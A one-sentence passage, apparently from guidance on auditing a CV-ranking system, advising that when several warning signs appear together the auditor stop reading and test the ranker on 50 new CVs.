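One of these alone may have an innocent explanation, but if several appear together, the auditor should stop reading and run 50 new CVs through the ranker.
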